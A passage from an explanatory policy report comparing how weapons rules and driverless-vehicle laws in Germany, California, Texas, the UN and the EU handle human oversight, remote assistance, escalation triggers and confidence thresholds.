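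The Department of Defense also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Each weapon must have proved reliable and effective under realistic conditions, and any AI in it must comply with the department's ethical principles.

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. According to Just Security, the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons. Patriot's semi-automatic mode roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and its automatic mode roughly matches the operator-supervised one.

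The main criticism is that "appropriate" is too vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomes the recognition of human judgment but says the revision missed a chance to resolve the 2012 text's ambiguity. Patriot's history supports this concern. Hawley writes that automated air defences had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, a "warm body" at the controls could be enough to satisfy it.

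Defenders value the flexibility. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the directive bans no particular weapon, and quotes Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the policy, calling its basic approach "sound". A later Breaking Defense article describes the revision's flowchart for approving weapons and its new working group as practical help for developers. Hawley's account is also an argument for flexible wording, because people could not approve each shot quickly enough in a large missile attack. A rule requiring approval for every shot might have the same effect as the Air Force's 2003 restriction.

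The pace of targeting has made the question more pressing. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September 2026 hearing in Washington where critics raised that concern.

The flexibility is reasonable, but the Pentagon could define "appropriate" separately for each weapon and test whether crews meet that definition. For Patriot, examiners could insert 100 false tracks into realistic exercises and count how many the crews reject in the time available. A crew that rejected 95 would be exercising judgment, while one that rejected five would be doing little more than delaying the computer's decision. The results would matter only if somebody acted on them, and nobody did when exercises exposed the faults in IFF before 2003.

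## What the law requires of an unsure vehicle

Germany's Road Traffic Act sets out when a driverless vehicle must contact a person, what it must send and what the person may approve. It is much more specific than the Pentagon's weapons directive, which does not define "appropriate" human judgment. Parliament added the German rules, sections 1d to 1l, in 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) calls them the first national framework for Level 4 vehicles.

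### Germany's procedure

The Act replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres from a distance and switch off the automated driving, but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, written while the law was being planned, explains that the supervisor can only approve or specify manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle, which does all the steering itself. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the law's starting points. Germany has allowed remote driving under a separate ordinance since December 2025.

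Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line. The procedure is as follows:

1. The vehicle works out that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, in this case by crossing the line.
2. It puts itself into a minimal risk state, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach and switching on its hazard lights.
3. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as passing the van on the left, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
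4. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
5. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

If nobody answers, the vehicle stays where it is. It must also stop if it loses its connection to the supervisor, and the supervisor must contact any passengers as soon as the vehicle stops.

This procedure starts when the vehicle's route conflicts with traffic law, a conflict the vehicle can detect only if it has read the scene correctly. For other problems that the vehicle cannot handle alone, a broader provision of the Act requires it to ask the supervisor, "with sufficient time reserve", to specify a manoeuvre, but the Act gives no number of seconds. The vehicle must also recognise the limits of its system and stop when it reaches them. According to the Library of Congress (2021), it must notify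 the supervisor immediately if its functions are impaired. These requirements do not help when a car confidently misreads a closed lane as open.

The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies if it would endanger people. American companies describe the same safeguard, and it has the same weakness for questions of fact, as in Austin. Step 4 is more useful because a supervisor who can't tell from the picture whether a school bus has its signals on is not allowed to approve the manoeuvre. The law in effect requires "unsure" to count as "no".

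An implementing ordinance, which the legal site Verkehrslexikon reproduces, adds duties for the manufacturer, the vehicle's owner and the supervisor. As issued in 2022, it required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Such a qualification probably helps a supervisor deal with a faulty sensor, but there is little reason to think engineers are better than other drivers at judging an unfamiliar junction.

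Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects to other parts of the ordinance in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). It calls a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate because the vehicles constantly check themselves. It also wants a more practical reading of the duty to remove a vehicle in a minimal risk state from the road without delay. The first objection is reasonable for faults that self-checks can detect. The duty to clear the road deserves more protection because it addresses what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout.

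### California's 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that for the first time regulate remote assistants as well as remote drivers. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* requires a company to train and certify each assistant for the type of request they answer. Every assistant must be able to immobilise the vehicle.

The rules are stricter for remote drivers than for assistants. Remote drivers need a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record, and their employer must assess the risk of fatigue. Assistants need only a valid driver's licence, and the section on them doesn't mention fatigue. The lighter rules make sense if advice is much less dangerous than steering, but the agent in Austin was an assistant, and a tired assistant can also misread a stop arm.

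The DMV confirmed to the legislature that the licence can also be foreign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June hearing. Waymo can therefore keep using its agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce.

California requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents to have available, but sets no staffing ratio. The section also sets no minimum number of agents and no time limit for answering a car's request.

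California law does set a time limit for answering emergency workers. Since 1 July 2026, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies to certify that someone who knows the vehicle's situation will pick up the emergency line within 30 seconds. When an emergency official sends a message closing an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. These limits address the long telephone delays during the blackout. But a company could meet them by moving agents from the cars' queue to the telephone, which would make the cars wait longer.

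Companies must also tell the DMV how a vehicle identifies bad weather that should make it stop, and how it reacts outside its operational design domain. This comes close to regulating the escalation trigger, and the DMV can ask for more information before granting a permit, but the rules don't specify when the trigger must fire.

The California State Assembly paper notes that the DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now limit a company's fleet, hours, roads or weather conditions. November's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is one such restriction, and the rest of the service kept running.

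### Texas and the United Nations

Texas relies more on companies' own assurances. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the state began enforcing this in May 2026. A company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for reaching a support specialist whenever the vehicles are operating. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The law was not fully in effect when the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin, but its general duty to obey traffic law would cover that incident, regardless of who gave the wrong answer.

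The UN's new global rules on automated driving, which take effect in January 2027, come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including Germany, can approve vehicles under one version. The United States and China belong only to the treaty behind the other version, which will not bind anyone there unless they write it into their own law.

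Both versions rest on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer whose vehicles depend on remote help must show that this arrangement is safe, so how well the rule works will depend on how rigorously the authorities examine the safety case. UN Regulation No. 157 is much more prescriptive and specifies a ten-second wait for the driver.

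| Rules | Confidence threshold | Time to answer the vehicle | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | None | "Sufficient" time, no figure | A technical supervisor, no ratio |
| California | None | None; 30 seconds for emergency workers | Company describes its own method |
| Texas | None | None | A specialist whom emergency services can reach |
| UN global rules | None | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case |

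### How EU oversight duties reach robots

The European Union's AI Act is more general. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state.

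The article doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must be able to respond or how many systems one person may oversee. A stop button satisfies part of the article for a robot arm bolted to the floor. The article's reference to a safe state matters more for a walking robot, because cutting its power may make it fall.

As passed in 2024, the Act counts AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is either a safety component or the product itself, and product law requires an outside body to assess the product. For machinery, that mainly means safety functions that rely on machine learning. A network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near could qualify. KnowNo's language model, which chooses between two bowls, probably would not, even though choosing the wrong bowl could start a fire.

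In May 2026, EU negotiators changed when the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The compromise also lets machinery comply with the Machinery Regulation instead of the Act's direct requirements, and allows the Commission to add AI requirements for machinery. For most robots, the Machinery Regulation therefore matters more than the Act.

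That regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and includes a duty to escalate. Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck, must have a supervisory function that alerts a human supervisor to present or impending dangers that need their intervention. The supervisor must have a full and accurate view of the machine's movement and surroundings, and may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position. The machine may not operate unless the function is active.

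A warehouse truck that loses its connection therefore has to stop, as a German driverless car does. The duty to give a warning is stronger than anything in Article 14, but it again depends on the machine detecting the danger. The regulation sets no maximum rate of missed dangers.

The AI Act leaves vehicles to their own type-approval law, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, although the Commission must take it into account when writing new vehicle rules. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already allow a "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle but not drive it.

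### Can people do the overseeing?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. Most relied on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people are bad at this. They defer to wrong advice, and when they overrule the algorithm, they are often wrong.

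The policies then give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human will make the final decision, and blame that human when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both.

A remote agent's answers to a robot are easier to check than government decisions. A judge deciding on bail may never learn whether a different decision would have been better, whereas a school bus's stop arm is either out or folded in. Under California's rules, a company can still reassure the public by truthfully saying that a trained and certified person answered each request, even if nobody has measured how often such people are wrong.

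Other researchers reply that oversight can work if designers create the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) identifies four. The overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. German law provides for the first two by letting the supervisor withhold approval and requiring the vehicle to send data. Rules on fatigue, like California's for remote drivers, help with the third.

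The two positions are closer than they look, because Green also accepts oversight backed by evidence. They differ mainly on who should bear the burden of proof. A robotaxi company could supply the proof cheaply by testing its agents on recorded scenes with known answers. Regulators have little reason to accept a training certificate alone when such a test is available. To measure automation bias, the test would need to show agents the car's own wrong label in some scenes. It would also need to run at the pace of a busy shift.

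### The federal proposals

Markey (2026) sent the findings of the Senate investigation to NHTSA on 31 March and asked the agency to investigate the industry's remote assistance. He acknowledges that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but argues that they can add new risks without proper oversight. He also promised a bill that, according to Capitol Releases, would set standards for where operators may work, their qualifications, how long the connection may take and what companies must report.

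Several other federal measures touch on the same problem:

- The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, before the investigation began, would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries.
- The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from obstructing emergency services. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in July.
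- The BUILD America 250 Act would create the first federal framework for driverless trucks, as Cannon (2026), in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, explains.
- The Trump administration is developing its own safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

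The trucking companies have long wanted a federal framework, but the industry objects to Markey's standards. Companies argue that their operators only advise the vehicle, that the vehicle can reject bad advice, and that a good network matters more than an operator's location. The blackout figures on delay support the argument about location, but the Austin incident weakens the claim that the vehicle can reject bad advice.

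A bill in Washington, DC, goes further on staffing than the federal bills. Its November version would let the city's regulator set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit operators' hours, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). It would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

A ratio is easy to check, but it does not determine how long a car waits. Suppose the regulator required one operator for every 40 vehicles, or five for a fleet of 200. If an answer takes 30 seconds, five operators can handle 600 requests an hour, or three per vehicle. If each vehicle asks once an hour, the operators are busy a third of the time and waits are short. If each asks four times an hour, a queue forms even though the company obeys the rule. A limit on waiting times would work in both cases and still let a company reduce its staff as its cars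 improved.

### Whether companies must disclose their request rates

No federal or California rule requires companies to publish how often their cars ask for help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey. California has ended its disengagement reports, in which companies listed each time the automated driving was switched off. But those reports covered only test vehicles, so they would not have shown how often Waymo's commercial fleet asks for help.

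California now requires test and commercial fleets to report "vehicle immobilizations." A stop counts if the vehicle is in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the scene or remotely. A company must report how long each stop lasted, what it tried first, and whether the vehicle obstructed an emergency.

The definition of immobilisation leaves out a car that waits in a junction for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on. The California State Assembly paper gives the San Francisco blackout as an example of immobilisation, but most of the long stops that day would probably not appear in the new reports, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The AV Safety Data Act could cover these stops if its "unplanned stoppages" include every long stop, however it ends.

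German law requires more records. The vehicle's owner must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres and data on the connection, including its delay. The federal motor authority may collect these records, so it could calculate how often a fleet depended on its supervisors, but the public would not automatically see the result.

The companies are right that a raw request rate can mislead. Suppose one company's cars send 100 requests per 1,000 miles but resolve 90 of them before anyone replies, while another's send 20 and wait for every answer. The first company appears five times as dependent on people, even though the second needs an answer twice as often. Publishing only the raw rate would also encourage companies to suppress requests, so their cars could more often fail to ask when they should.

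This is a reason to publish better figures. Companies could report how many requests needed an answer, how long cars stood in a lane while waiting, and how many answers were wrong. Waymo already measures its agents' correctness and handling time, so reporting them would take little extra work. Competitors might learn something about Waymo's costs, but the regulator could delay publication by a few months to make the information less valuable to them.

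### Should the law set a confidence threshold?

A legal threshold, such as a duty to ask whenever confidence falls below 0.985, would be easy to enforce from a car's logs. It would also stop companies from quietly lowering their thresholds to save on staff. A company that did this today would have fewer calls and lower costs, its fleet would seem more autonomous, and outsiders might not find out until after a crash.

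But confidence scores from different systems don't measure the same thing. In the formula from the section on construction zones, a network computes its confidence from *s*, the evidence for one label minus the evidence for the other. If an engineer doubles *s* in every scene, the network still picks the same labels and makes the same mistakes, but a confidence of 0.89 becomes 0.985. The car would then meet the legal threshold in many more scenes without being any safer.

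The law could require calibrated scores, so that readings scored at 0.985 must be right 98.5% of the time. This would catch the engineer's trick, but the result would still depend on which roads the company tested. The regulator would also have to define what the score covers, because one company may score each object and another the whole manoeuvre. A car with an independent 98.5% chance of reading each object correctly has only an 86% chance of reading all the objects correctly in a scene with ten.

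A single number would also be wrong for many situations, because the inputs to the cost rule vary by place. During the blackout, requiring every unsure car to ask would have made the queue longer.

Numerical limits work better for quantities that mean the same thing for every company. Thirty seconds on the telephone, for example, is the same length of time whichever software the car uses. A regulator could also limit how long a car may stand in a traffic lane while it waits for an answer.

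The law could regulate the trigger itself by requiring a test of the car's behavior. An examiner could stage scenes in which a careful system ought to ask or stop, such as a school bus with a half-hidden stop arm or a lane with oddly placed cones, and count the missed triggers. If a car missed none in 300 independent scenes, the examiner could be 95% confident that its rate of missed triggers in such scenes was below about 1%. The test would also need ordinary scenes and a limit on needless calls, because otherwise a car that always asked for help would pass.

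Such a test would be expensive. Companies use different sensors, so an examiner can't play the same video to every car and would need a test track or a separate simulation for each system. Companies would also learn the scenes and train for them, so the examiner would have to keep changing them. A cheaper first step would be to make each company declare its threshold to the regulator, explain that choice, and report how often readings just above the threshold proved wrong. The regulator could not rank companies by these figures, but it could see when a company lowered its threshold or when its scores became less reliable on new roads.
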